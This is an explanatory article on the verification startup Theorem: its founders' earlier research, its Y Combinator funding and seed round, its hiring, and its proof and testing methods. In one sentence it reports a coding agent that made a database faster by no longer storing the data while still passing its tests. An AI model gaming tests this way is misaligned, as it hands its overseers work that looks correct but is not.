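# Theorem: the founding and early history of an AI software-verification startup

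## What is Theorem, and what problem was it founded to solve?

Theorem is a San Francisco software company that builds AI to prove mathematically that programs do what they should, including programs that other AI models write. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal founded it in 2025 and took it through the Spring 2025 batch of Y Combinator, a programme that funds and coaches startups in groups. Gross is a programming-languages researcher whose earlier verified cryptography protects web traffic, and Agrawal is a machine-learning research engineer. The four-person company describes itself in its Y Combinator listing as a research lab for AI and programming languages.

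### Proofs, tests and the price of proofs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise statement of what it should do, for every input the statement covers. Engineers call that statement the specification. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, gives a compact example: lean-zip, a program for a common data compression format. Its specification requires that anyone who compresses data and then decompresses it gets the original back. In symbols, for all data *d* and every compression setting *s*:

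decompress(compress(*d*, *s*)) = *d*

A tester would run some files through and compare, while a proof covers every *d* and *s*. Testing also has no natural stopping point. Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded another verification company, says in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* that existing tools find plenty of problems, but their users never know whether one more remains. Tests can also miss obvious failures. Lorica describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the result passed its tests.

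People write such proofs in proof assistants like Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, software that checks every step mechanically. If the checker is sound, nobody has to read a proof or trust its author, so an unreliable author such as a language model can write it, although someone still has to read the specification.

For decades, few organisations could afford formal verification unless a software failure could be catastrophic. VentureBeat reports that it took hold in avionics, nuclear reactor controls and cryptographic protocols, and often required eight lines of proof for each line of code. Theorem's *lf-lean*, a February 2026 post about translating a textbook from Rocq to Lean with proofs, includes the company's own survey of landmark projects such as seL4 (an operating-system kernel) and CompCert (a C compiler). The median team verified about 2,558 lines of code per person-year. The same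 post puts ordinary programming at 50,000 to 100,000 lines per person-year, which makes producing verified code twenty to forty times slower. There was also a technical obstacle. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that older languages such as COBOL may lack a mathematical account of what their expressions mean, which a prover needs.

AI models now write proofs in place of specialists with doctorates, but they have not made the proofs shorter. When Theorem and the AI company Anthropic verified a set of open-source libraries in October 2026, the proofs ran to about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is about 33 lines per instruction, though the figure is not directly comparable with the old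 ratio of eight to one, because an instruction is a smaller unit than a line of source code.

### The mission in four wordings

The company has described its purpose in several ways:

- "Program verification so even your systems engineers can vibecode" is the tagline on the Y Combinator listing. To vibecode is to let an AI write code and accept it without reading it closely. Systems engineers, who write software close to the hardware, can least afford to work that way. The tagline was in use by 27 January 2026, when Huge Magazine's *Theorem Wants to Make Formal Verification Fast Enough* (2026) printed it.
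- Models that make program verification "10,000 times faster" are the promise in the company description that the investor database Altss reproduces. Huge Magazine repeated it on the same January day.
- Closing an "oversight gap" between what AI writes and what people can check was the founders' theme when they announced their seed round to VentureBeat.
- AI "as capable at program verification as it is at writing Python" is the goal on the homepage of Theorem. A post of 5 February 2026 appears beneath it, so the line stood there on that day or later, though it may be older.

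In all four wordings, AI does the proving and the customer is a working engineer. Gross told VentureBeat that Theorem differs from its competitors by focusing on software rather than mathematics. The standard of success changes across the wordings, from ease of use to speed to parity with ordinary coding. The emphasis changes too, since the tagline is about letting engineers stop reading code, while the oversight language is about keeping control of it. Agrawal combined the two ideas, saying that everyone should be able to harness "a Linus Torvalds-level AI", after the creator of Linux, and still oversee its work. Theorem may well have used the wordings at the same time, so the differences probably reflect audience more than any change of mind.

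The claim of 10,000 times faster is the weakest of these because it comes with no baseline or specific task. In *lf-lean*, Theorem reports a 350-fold speed-up, from an estimated 2.75 person-years of human work to about 15 hours. That is a large gain, but only about a twenty-ninth of what the slogan claims. A figure near 10,000 is not absurd, though. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, a post on the blog johndcook.com, estimates that formalising a 166-page mathematics paper from OpenAI by hand would have taken 132,800 person-hours, and OpenAI verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours. The ratio is about 7,800, but it compares human labour with machine running time, depends on a guess about how much harder research papers are than textbooks, and concerns mathematics, not software. The slogan is best read as an ambition. The Python claim has no number but is still easier to hold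 the company to, although the standard keeps rising as models get better at Python.

### Why the founders think review cannot keep up

Theorem's argument starts from the volume of AI-written code. When VentureBeat asked whether such code was already outpacing human review, Gross answered "We're already there", and added that he would not know how to review 60,000 lines. *lf-lean* argues that human review effort grows in proportion to the amount of code, while the amount of code that models can write grows exponentially. Better review tools reduce the effort per line, but total effort still grows in proportion to the code, so either deployment waits for reviewers or code ships unreviewed.

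Some support for this comes from a buyer of such tools. The trading firm Jane Street announced in June 2026 that it was building a formal-methods team after earlier doubts, because coding agents had lowered the cost of the methods and made verification a more pressing bottleneck. (It is not a complete stranger to Theorem, whose team includes people who have worked there.)

The founders also make an argument about security. AI makes flaws easier to find and exploit. Because an attacker needs only one flaw, a defender who hunts for them one at a time has to find them all, and has to start again whenever a stronger model appears. But if a proof rules out a kind of error in a program, a better attacker gains nothing by searching for it. Gross calls this "asymmetric defense", meaning protection that scales without a matching rise in resources, and told VentureBeat that nothing else would last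 more than a few generations of models. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) makes much the same case, but Gross and Agrawal helped write it, so it should not count as independent agreement.

Gross went further and called asymmetric defence the "only viable solution", which is too strong because cheap bug-hunting also helps defenders, who can search before they release. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, where software breaks the unstated rules of how it should behave, and found that the simplest methods worked best. A company could get a good deal safer that way without proving anything. But the founders are right that it would still face Barrett's problem of not knowing when it had finished.

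If this argument is right, people review the specification instead of the code, and a machine checks that the code meets the specification. Human effort then depends on the length of the specification, no matter how long the code gets.

### A parser that nobody read

Gross's main example is a customer, not named by VentureBeat, with a 1,500-page PDF specification and an old parser that leaked memory and crashed. A parser is a program that turns raw data into a structured form other programs can use. This one handled 10 megabits per second, but the customer needed 1 gigabit, a hundred times more, with no new errors.

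The 1,500 pages became an executable specification of a few hundred lines, a program whose output is correct by definition. Theorem's system generated 16,000 lines of production code. An "equivalence-checking harness" then compared the new code's behaviour with the specification's, and the customer deployed the parser without manual review. At the historical median rate in *lf-lean*, verifying 16,000 lines would have taken more than six person-years.

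It matters whether the harness proved the two programs equivalent or tested them. A proof would show that fast(*x*) = spec(*x*) for every input *x*. A test would run both programs on many generated inputs and compare the results. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, call this differential fuzzing and note that it catches some errors with little effort but does not establish equivalence. A fast parser can soon meet errors that such testing missed. Suppose that messages average 1,000 bits and that one in a billion triggers a mistake. A harness that tried 100 million random messages would have about a one-in-ten chance of finding the mistake. In service at 1 gigabit per second, the parser would make it roughly every seventeen minutes.

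There is evidence on both sides. Huge Magazine describes a Theorem workflow called "program equivalence driven development", in which an engineer writes a simple reference version, the platform produces a fast one, and a mathematical proof shows they behave identically. That closely matches the parser story. "Equivalence checking" is the chip industry's name for a formal method, and Theorem has customers in chip-design software. On the other hand, "harness" is a testing term, and a specification has to be executable for a test but not for a proof. VentureBeat also says the company's system works by "fractional proof decomposition". Theorem's homepage presents this, despite its name, as a way to scale testing, built partly on property-based tests, which check a general property on many generated inputs.

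A test seems somewhat more likely, and nothing in the published account supports calling it a proof. If it was a test, Gross's assurance that "no information is lost during parsing" holds for the inputs the harness tried and is a reasonable assumption for the rest.

### A proof is only as good as its specification

Even if the harness delivered a proof, the customer would still have to trust that a few hundred lines accurately represented the 1,500-page PDF, because no proof assistant can compare a program with a document written in English. If whoever wrote those lines misread a rule, the proof would guarantee that the 16,000-line program contained the same mistake.

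This is the main objection to Theorem's approach, and people who favour formal verification make it most sharply. Tolmach and Klaus, who write for Runtime Verification, a company in the same business, argue that a checked proof shows that a theorem follows from certain definitions. People must still judge whether the definitions describe the real program and whether the theorem is what anyone wanted. The danger grows if an AI also writes the specification. Tolmach and Klaus cite researchers who asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to specify how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude essentially returned the specification from the appendix of the original paper on the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. In another study they cite, an agent wrote formal mathematical statements that compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of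 the time. In its account of the parser, VentureBeat doesn't say whether a person or an AI wrote the few hundred lines.

A specification can also be correct but cover too little. The October 2026 proofs by Anthropic and Theorem show that programs exit without a crash, memory error or failed assertion on any input under 64 megabytes, in a modelled computing environment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the libraries may still have other bugs. A decompressor that returned the wrong file, for example, could still satisfy a no-crash specification.

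Lean-zip is an example of this. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results of a stress test that found no memory errors in the application code in 105 million runs. The test did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. kirancodes.me explains one of them: a 156-byte file listed as containing several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash, because nobody had verified the parser that reads the archive's headers.

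Theorem replies that a short specification is much easier to get right than the code it governs. One careful reader can keep a few hundred lines in mind but not 16,000, so even an imperfect specification leaves fewer places for mistakes. Specifications are not always short, however. Diminished Capacity's *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* observes that a formal description of the C language is very long and that long specifications have bugs just as programs do. *lf-lean* offers a stronger version of the reply for such cases. When the job is to translate, speed up or tidy an existing program, the old program can serve as the specification, and "correct" means that the new one behaves the same way. People then review the general definition of sameness once, and it covers every later job of that type. The company adds that much new work on a large codebase is a transformation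 of existing features.

How much ordinary software the reply covers depends on how far that last claim holds. The claim is convincing for translation and optimisation, but much less so for a program that does something new. The parser was a harder case than it looks because the customer's old program leaked and crashed, so it could not simply serve as the standard. Someone had to derive the standard by interpreting the 1,500-page PDF.

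## What had Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal done before?

Before Theorem, Gross worked mainly on software that can be specified in one line. He earned a degree in mathematics and physics at MIT in 2013, then stayed for a doctorate in computer science under Adam Chlipala, completed in 2021. According to his CV, his main project there was Fiat Cryptography, a system that writes the arithmetic routines inside encryption software and proves them correct.

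### Fast arithmetic with a proof attached

Browsers and servers agree on encryption keys by doing arithmetic on very large whole numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime *p*. For Curve25519, one of the two most widely used schemes of this type, the prime is 2²⁵⁵ − 19. The specification of addition is simply:

add(*x*, *y*) = (*x* + *y*) mod *p*

The code is hard to make fast. Most processors handle 32 or 64 bits at a time, so programmers split each number into pieces called limbs, and the fastest split depends on both the prime and the chip. A few specialists used to write each version by hand and start again when either changed.

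*Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2020), which Gross co-wrote, describes the alternative. The team studied the handwritten code and restated its tricks in Rocq as general templates, with the prime and the chip's word size as parameters. They proved the templates correct once, for all values of those parameters. An engineer then supplies a particular prime and word size, and a compiler that the team also proved correct produces the code. The compiler first carries out every step that doesn't depend on the program's inputs, which leaves a plain sequence of additions and multiplications. Next it calculates how large each intermediate value can get and picks a variable wide enough to hold it. Finally it prints the result as C, Go or Rust.

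The paper's worked example uses the smaller prime 2¹²⁷ − 1. Each number has three limbs, so that *s* = *s*₀ + 2⁴³*s*₁ + 2⁸⁵*s*₂. Multiplying *s* by *t* gives nine products, and three of them carry a weight of 2¹²⁷ or more. Since 2¹²⁷ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the prime, those three can move down to the lower limbs with no division at all:

(*s*₀*t*₀ + 2*s*₁*t*₂ + 2*s*₂*t*₁) + 2⁴³(*s*₀*t*₁ + *s*₁*t*₀ + *s*₂*t*₂) + 2⁸⁵(*s*₀*t*₂ + 2*s*₁*t*₁ + *s*₂*t*₀)

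If a programmer forgets one of the 2s, the code runs quickly but gives wrong answers. The proof rules out this mistake, provided that Rocq's checker, the printing step and the C compiler all work properly.

The generated code was also fast, taking 152,195 processor cycles on the team's Curve25519 benchmark, compared with 168,502 for the best-known handwritten C and 121,444 for the fastest handwritten assembly. Gross later co-wrote CryptOpt (2023), which searches at random for faster assembly and then proves the result equivalent to the original program.

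### Half the web, or trillions of connections?

Google adopted the code in BoringSSL, the encryption library that Chrome and Android use. BoringSSL's commit message *curve25519* records that engineers translated each operation from Fiat Cryptography's output. Deployment began in early 2018, according to MIT News' *Automated cryptocode generator is helping secure the web*. MIT CSAIL's *High-Assurance Cryptography* also lists Firefox as a user.

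Theorem's own figure is harder to check. The company says in Y Combinator's *Jobs at Theorem* that its team developed cryptography securing "trillions of daily internet connections", and VentureBeat printed much the same. Erbsen and colleagues give a share, about half of the HTTPS connections that browsers open worldwide, instead of a count. They calculated this by multiplying Chrome's market share of about 60% by the 90% of connections that use one of the two schemes they had verified.

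The figure of "trillions" a day seems high for browsing alone. If the code handles half of all browser connections, two trillion a day would mean four trillion in total, or about 800 for each of roughly five billion internet users. But Android and most of Google's servers also use BoringSSL, so the order of magnitude could still be right. Evidence from outside the company supports "about half of browser connections" at the end of the 2010s, though the proofs cover only the arithmetic in those connections, not all of HTTPS.

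Gross told VentureBeat that the project took fifteen person-years. His estimate is plausible, since five people wrote the paper and three years each would come to fifteen. He shares the credit with his co-authors, including Andres Erbsen, who is listed first. According to his CV, Gross led the development of the compiler and did two internships at Google, one formalising the arithmetic in 2016 and one helping to bring it into Chrome in 2018.

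### Why proofs were slow to check

Proofs take computer time as well as human labour, and Gross's thesis, *Performance Engineering of Proof-Based Software Systems at scale* (2021), is about the computer time. In *Ph.D. Defense of Jason Gross*, his notice to other users of the proof assistant Coq, he gave the thesis a second title, "Why is Coq so Slow‽ and How Do We Fix It?"

Gross explained the problem to Daniel Filan in the podcast episode *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025). Checking a proof about a ten-line function might take seconds or minutes, but the time can grow exponentially with the function's length. He had calculated that one proof would take more than 4 million years. Almost all of the delay came from the proof assistant's bookkeeping, such as keeping track of hypotheses, rather than from the program under study. Gross guessed that between zero and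 two performance engineers had been employed to work on Coq in roughly forty years.

His solution was a rewriting engine. Engineers prove each simplification rule separately, and the engine combines the rules into a fast program that needs no new proof. Gross reports in *Papers and Presentations* that the engine made Fiat Cryptography's compiler about 1,000 times faster. After his doctorate, he joined the proof assistant's core development team and the research staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

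### Agrawal's research and earlier work

Agrawal came from machine learning. According to her profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for AI-safety researchers, she has worked on AI alignment since 2023. Her areas include interpretability, robustness against attack, and evaluating and forecasting AI's ability to do research. Before that she worked in quantitative trading and mathematics education.

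Her publications fit that description. ML Anthology lists twelve entries under *Agrawal, Rajashree* but only seven titles, because it counts workshop and conference versions separately. Four of the seven concern jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its safety rules. One of these, *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2024), has 34 authors, and another reports a failure to find images that would work as jailbreaks across different vision-language models. A fifth paper examines whether models must deteriorate when they train on data that earlier models produced. Agrawal is a middle author on all of these, so they show her field more clearly than her personal contribution.

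Theorem's hiring text also mentions raising tens of millions of dollars for nonprofits and building experimental educational programmes for hundreds of students, without naming who did either. The education work could be Agrawal's, but Gross has taught too, at MIT and Monsoon Math Camp. Neither founder's profile mentions the fundraising, and Agrawal's does not say whether she is one of the team's former Jane Street employees.

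### Proving what a small model does

The founders' main joint project before Theorem applied proof to neural networks. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues wanted to know whether they could guarantee a trained model's accuracy without running it on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), they chose an easy case, training 151 tiny transformers (the type of network behind language models) to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and name the largest. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

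Each theorem in the paper states that a given model's accuracy is at least some figure *b*. The first part of the proof shows that a certain calculation gives a valid lower bound for any model of this design. The second part is a record of running that calculation on the given model. It is far longer than the first, so the team measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

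The crudest proof is to run the model on all 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. This takes about a minute for four numbers. Gross told Filan that for twenty numbers it would take roughly as long as training GPT-4.

To do better, the team had to find out how the models worked. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into steps that people can follow. In these models, the steps were simple. A model attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers has little effect.

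Those facts remove most of the checking. Take the input 40, 62, 3, 0. The team showed that if a model of this design correctly picks 62 from every sequence built out of 62, the final 0 and at most one of the other numbers, then it also picks 62 from the original mixture. Sequences with at most three distinct numbers therefore settle the rest. Using more of the interpretation shortens the proof again, but at a price:

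| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about how the model works | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The model's separate pathways, and the unimportance of order | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | Also the steady preference for larger numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. When nobody understands part of a model, a prover can either check that part case by case, which makes the proof longer, or assume that it behaves as badly as possible, which weakens the guarantee. The paper calls the second option "pessimal ablation". Understanding more of the model shortens the proof because fewer parts need either treatment.

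The team tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of which were variants of the sub-cubic one. Among the short proofs, those based on a more faithful account of how the model worked tended to give tighter guarantees, though the results varied considerably. The team acknowledged in the paper that the proofs yielded no qualitatively new insight into the models. So the evidence that understanding a model leads to shorter proofs is stronger than the evidence for the reverse.

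### The noise problem

The sub-cubic proof falls 30 points short of perfect accuracy mainly because it assumes the worst case for several parts of the model separately, even when those cases can't occur together. The team met a different obstacle when it tried to simplify the proof further. A model's attention pattern is the product of several matrices, and multiplying them out takes more computation as models grow. One simple pattern dominates the product, and the rest is small values with no visible structure, which the team calls noise. The noise does almost no harm in practice, but a proof has to establish that, and checking it exactly requires multiplying out the matrices.

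The only alternative that takes little compute is to assume that every small error pushes in the worst direction. When the team kept only the dominant pattern and bounded the noise carefully, the average guarantee fell from 70.2% to 67.5%, but with a cruder bound it fell to 28.4%. The slides for *Compact Proofs* (2024), a talk on the project at the Topos Institute, include a worse case. The true size of the error, measured as the largest difference within a row, was about 1.8. An estimate that took less compute put it at 5.7, and one that bounded each matrix in turn put it at 97, which is high enough to make the guarantee of accuracy worthless. These models had only one layer, and the slides list exponential growth with the number of layers as an open problem.

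Later work made limited progress. Gross and three other researchers studied networks trained on group operations, a family of abstract arithmetic problems. For 45% of the models, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy in 30% of the time that brute force takes. That is roughly a threefold speedup, far short of a factor of four million.

According to the paper's statement of contributions, Gross led the project, conceived the proof-based approach, ran the four-number experiments, devised the strategies and wrote up the formal proofs. Agrawal helped steer the project, contributed to a preliminary experiment with two numbers, developed pessimal ablation and worked on how to frame the results. Lawrence Chan, who later advised on *lf-lean*, led the writing. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose theory team is known as ARC Theory, funded the project. The center's founder, Paul Christiano,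 gave the project its initial support, and Gross describes him as a loose adviser in a February 2024 talk, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*.

The two founders also worked together on proof software. *Towards a Scalable Proof Engine*, a 2024 journal paper by Gross, Erbsen, Agrawal and two others, extended the thesis work on making Rocq faster. The paper attracted less notice than the work on compact proofs but is closer to what Theorem sells.

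### From proofs about models to proofs about code

Gross gave the fullest account of why they started a company in the last few minutes of his interview with Filan, which came out in March 2025. (They probably recorded it around the start of February, since Gross mentions that OpenAI's o3-mini model had just appeared.) He said that he and Agrawal were founding a startup and had not decided whether it would be for-profit. They were doing so because he thought AI-written code would soon proliferate, and he wanted automated verification to be ready for it.

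He also thought the timing was right. Proofs about software are long and tedious but rarely deep, and he judged that the leading models could already reason well enough to write them. He saw the remaining work as engineering. Models had seen far less proof code than Python. Because an almost correct proof is still wrong, they also needed training in using the checker's error messages to repair proofs. Proof assistants had to get faster too, a problem he had worked on in his thesis. He did not want to advance the models' reasoning ability itself, saying that doing so "wouldn't necessarily be good for safety anyway".

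Gross named two possible first demonstrations. One was a tool that would automatically prove that tidying up a program had not changed its behaviour. The other was translation between proof assistants, which Theorem carried out eleven months later in *lf-lean*.

Gross more likely turned to ordinary software because he saw code as a nearer and more useful target than because noise had defeated the compact-proofs project. He told Filan that he had found no fundamental obstacle to scaling the proofs up, and he was still running a compact-proofs project at the time. Parts of the interview do support the other explanation. Gross says of neural networks that "It's very hard to get proofs about things", and he expects proving what AI systems produce to be much easier than proving the systems themselves. But he never gives that as the reason for founding the company.

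Fiat Cryptography is the more obvious precursor to Theorem's work. Its engineers proved a general template once and reused it for every prime. They also verified existing production code by proving it equivalent to code they had generated. Theorem's plan to use an old program as the specification for a new one closely resembles this second method, although Gross doesn't draw the connection in the interview.

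Much less information is available about Agrawal's side of the story. Her MATS profile calls the venture "a new project in security for the post-AGI world", meaning a world with AI as capable as people in every area. Neither she nor Gross appears to have published a full account of how they reached the decision.

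## How was the company started, funded and staffed?

When Gross spoke to Filan in early 2025, he and Agrawal had not decided whether their startup would be for-profit. They must have chosen for-profit within months, because they joined Y Combinator's Spring 2025 batch, and Y Combinator buys a stake in the companies it accepts. Y Combinator gives 2025 as the founding year but no exact date.

The newsletter *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, which follows research on AI with formal safety guarantees, puts Theorem in the Winter 2025 batch instead. This is almost certainly a mistake, because Y Combinator lists the company under P25, its code for spring 2025, and a winter batch would already have been running when Gross was still undecided.

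### The launch

The same newsletter is the best evidence of when Theorem launched publicly. The issue covers May and June 2025 and refers to a 30 June grant deadline as upcoming, so the launch happened before then.

In the launch text, the founders said that as models got better at writing code, human review would be the bottleneck to "safely deploying vastly more computation in the world". They called AIs "untrusted generators" and wanted a way to use them in critical systems without fully understanding how they would behave in new situations. This departed from the compact-proofs project, in which a short proof depended on understanding the model.

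The newsletter's writer, who called the founders friends, had seen some of the technology and described it as "fantastic". The friendship makes this praise weak evidence by itself, but the writer was also avoiding any project that Theorem could do better.

The same issue covers Verina, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean. With one try at each task, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code 61.4% of the time and a successful proof only 3.6% of the time. The low proof rate is somewhat at odds with Gross's optimism a few months earlier, although with a single try a model can't use the checker's error messages to repair its proof.

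Theorem sought users as well as researchers' approval. Altss reproduces, without a date, a company description that invites anyone with "complicated code that needs to be correct and secure" to sign up for an early (beta) version of its product. According to VentureBeat, Theorem was working with customers in AI research, chip-design software and computing on graphics processors by January 2026.

### What Y Combinator gives and takes

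Y Combinator offers every company the same $500,000 in two parts. It invests $125,000 for a fixed 7%, which values a new company at about $1.8 million, and the other $375,000 through an "uncapped MFN safe". A safe is an agreement in which an investor pays now and receives shares later, when the company sells shares at a set price. "Uncapped" means there is no maximum valuation for calculating how many shares the investor gets. MFN stands for "most favoured nation", a clause that lets Y Combinator adopt the best terms the startup gives to later investors of the same kind.

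The final stake therefore depends on how well the startup does at raising money. If later investors buy in at a valuation of *V* dollars, counting the new money, then Y Combinator's share before any further dilution is roughly:

7% + 375,000 / *V*

The second part is 2.5% at $15 million, for a total of 9.5%, and 1.25% at $30 million, for a total of 8.25%.

The deal was in force in 2025. Walker (2025), in *The YC Deal Is Right in Line With Market SAFE Terms*, calls it "$500,000 for 7%" and notes that 7% was also the median stake startups sold for that sum that year. The comparison makes the deal look slightly better for founders than it is because it omits the second part. Founders give up somewhat more than the median in return for the programme's advice and access to investors. Y Combinator commits the money on the day it accepts a company and sets no milestones.

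YC startups get access to investors mostly through Demo Day, when their batch presents. The Spring 2025 event took place on Wednesday 11 June, according to Temkin (2025), in *11 startups from YC Demo Day that investors are talking about*. Oak (2025), in *Decoding YC's S25 Demo Day*, counted 144 startups, with one minute each, and more than 1,500 investors. Working on AI would not have made Theorem stand out, since Temkin found that nearly every company presenting had something to do with it.

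### The seed round

Theorem published its first research post on 7 October 2025 and announced a $6 million seed round the following January, almost certainly on Tuesday 27 January. VentureBeat reports only that the announcement came on a Tuesday, and Huge Magazine's article on the company is dated 27 January. StartupIntros (2026), a funding database, lists 29 January, but that was a Thursday.

The founders may have raised the money well before they announced it. Oak notes that many Y Combinator teams already have written offers from investors by Demo Day, and Theorem announced its funding more than seven months after its batch's Demo Day. VentureBeat does not give a valuation or the amount each investor put in. It is also unclear whether the $6 million includes Y Combinator's original $500,000.

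Khosla Ventures, a Silicon Valley venture-capital firm, led the round. Y Combinator invested again, alongside the investment firms e14, SAIF and Halcyon. The individual investors included Blake Borgesson, who co-founded the drug-discovery company Recursion Pharmaceuticals, and Arthur Breitman, who co-founded the blockchain platform Tezos.

VentureBeat does not report why any of the investors backed Theorem. SAIF is presumably the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, and its name suggests an AI safety motive. Theorem pitched both oversight and speed, and either could have attracted the other investors.

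The company planned to spend the money on more staff, on computing power to train its verification models, and on expanding into robotics, renewable energy, cryptocurrency and drug synthesis. The last two are close to the businesses that Breitman and Borgesson founded. These were ambitious plans for a company of four people, and none of the four industries was among the customer areas that VentureBeat named.

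### Four people and eleven authors

VentureBeat and Y Combinator both put the team at four. Yet *lf-lean*, which Theorem published nine days after the funding announcement, has eleven authors. Theorem describes what each of them did:

| Author | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Jason Gross | Led the project; built the programs that generate each specification and grade the result |
| Rajashree Agrawal | Co-led the project; developed the general framework for specifications; wrote the post |
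| Vishesh Saraswat | Co-developed the agent harness, the software that runs the AI models; worked on the interactive display |
| Jeffrey Chang | Co-developed the agent harness; contributed to the post |
| Harshikaa Agrawal | Built tools for analysing the agents' performance; contributed to the harness |
| Vaidehi Agarwalla | Designed diagrams; collected data on past verification projects |
| Robert Zhang | Worked out the human solutions to the hardest problems; developed the study comparing task lengths |
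| Twm Stone, Shiki Vaahan, Jacob Green | Extracted the original problems from the textbook |
| Lawrence Chan | Advised on the writing and the presentation of results |

The post does not identify which authors were employees. If the team of four included the two founders, at most two of the other nine authors were on it. The rest could have been contractors, fellows, volunteers or people who had already left. Authorship did not require a job at the company or technical work on the project, since Chan is listed as an author for his advice on the post.

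The contributions still give some idea of how the work was divided. Gross built the part that decides whether a translation is correct, which follows from his years of work with proof assistants. Saraswat, Chang and Harshikaa Agrawal worked on getting AI models to produce the translations. VentureBeat describes Rajashree Agrawal's job as training the models behind the company's verification system.

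### The job notices

Y Combinator's listing shows four openings in San Francisco. The machine-learning research engineer and systems engineer jobs paid $150,000 to $250,000 and were open to new graduates. The machine-learning research scientist and senior software engineer jobs paid $300,000 to $500,000 and required at least three years' experience. Filling all four would have cost $900,000 to $1.5 million a year in salary, or 15% to 25% of the seed round, before computing costs.

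Y Combinator's *Senior SWE* job notice described two kinds of work. The first was post-training, the further training a language model receives after its initial training on a large body of text, to serve the company's goal of parity with Python. The second was building interfaces for programs that have a simple specification but a complicated implementation. An engineer could use these interfaces to find bugs, produce design documents or meet requirements that leave a program's results unchanged, such as speed. The position was full-time with visa sponsorship, and the contact was Rajashree Agrawal.

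The notice describes character more than credentials. Theorem wanted people who choose projects "a few orders of magnitude bigger, faster, or harder" than the state of the art, and who try things before they become fashionable. It also wanted them to enjoy helping colleagues, including with dull tasks that hold up the work, to look for satisfying explanations of how things work, and to have practice finishing the difficult last part of a project. Zero G Talent's *Systems Engineer*, a job-board copy of one of the lower-paid notices, has the same list word for word, so the company wanted the same temperament from a new graduate as from a senior engineer.

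The senior notice requires neither a doctorate nor experience with proof assistants. This is surprising for a verification company, but it fits Gross's remark to VentureBeat about proofs: "Now, AI writes all of it." If he is right, the company needed people who could train models and build products more than people who could write proofs by hand.

By May 2026 Theorem was offering different terms on its own careers page, *Join Us*. The page listed jobs for research engineers, research scientists and software engineers, all at $200,000 to $500,000 plus shares, and a research fellowship of three to six months at an annual rate of $125,000, or $31,250 to $62,500 in total. The company seems to have merged its old salary bands rather than raised pay generally, since the minimum for a research scientist fell from $300,000 to $200,000 while the maximum for a research engineer doubled.

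The careers page describes "a small team that is growing fast" and invites applications from managers as well as engineers and researchers. A company of four would probably not need managers, so Theorem had either grown by then or expected to soon. The page also describes the team's background differently from the Y Combinator version. It replaces fundraising and teaching with infrastructure that handles billions of dollars of transactions and the discovery of "tens of thousands of zero-days and jailbreaks". (A zero-day is a security flaw still unknown to the software's maker.) It also adds the financial firm Citadel to the list of former employers. These changes could reflect new hires or just a new description of the same people, since Agrawal had worked in trading herself.

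### After the seed round

Theorem was still a separate company in late October 2026, when it and Anthropic published their joint verification work. Anthropic called the work a collaboration, and *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) described Theorem as a formal-methods company working with Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the security risks of advanced models.

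Both founders signed Anthropic's post, which lists fifteen authors. Harshikaa Agrawal is the only other person who signed both that post and *lf-lean*. Her name on two projects eight months apart suggests a lasting connection with Theorem. But Anthropic lists the authors without their affiliations, so the post does not establish whether she was an employee or how many people Theorem had by then.

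Theorem does not appear to have announced another funding round or a change of ownership by early December 2026.

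## What did Theorem produce in its first eighteen months?

Theorem published three main results between October 2025 and October 2026: a method for finding rare bugs, a machine-checked translation of a textbook and, jointly with Anthropic, proofs about open-source libraries.

### A test for a bug that Anthropic had already found

Theorem's *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* introduced fractional proof decomposition, a technique meant to find rare bugs in fewer tries than random testing. If a fraction *p* of inputs triggers a bug, random testing needs about 1/*p* tries to find it, while the number of tries with Theorem's technique is meant to grow only with the logarithm of 1/*p*. For a one-in-a-billion bug, random testing would need about a billion tries, and the technique should need some multiple of 30. Speed matters because large projects run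 automated tests on every change, and engineers don't want to wait long for the results.

The technique splits one general property into smaller ones, each with its own property-based test, until every test takes little compute. As a simplified example, suppose a routine finds the largest of a million scores by finding the largest in each of 1,000 groups and then comparing those 1,000 results. Suppose also that a bug makes one group drop its largest score. A test of the whole routine on a million random scores fails only when the largest score overall is in that group, which happens one time in 1,000, so testers would go through about a billion scores before they saw a failure. If they tested each group separately, they would find the faulty one within a million scores.

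The smaller properties must together imply the general one, and showing this takes the kind of reasoning used in a proof. Sampling then replaces the rest of the proof, which presumably explains the word "fractional". Theorem combines this with partial evaluation, which Fiat Cryptography's compiler uses to carry out input-independent steps in advance.

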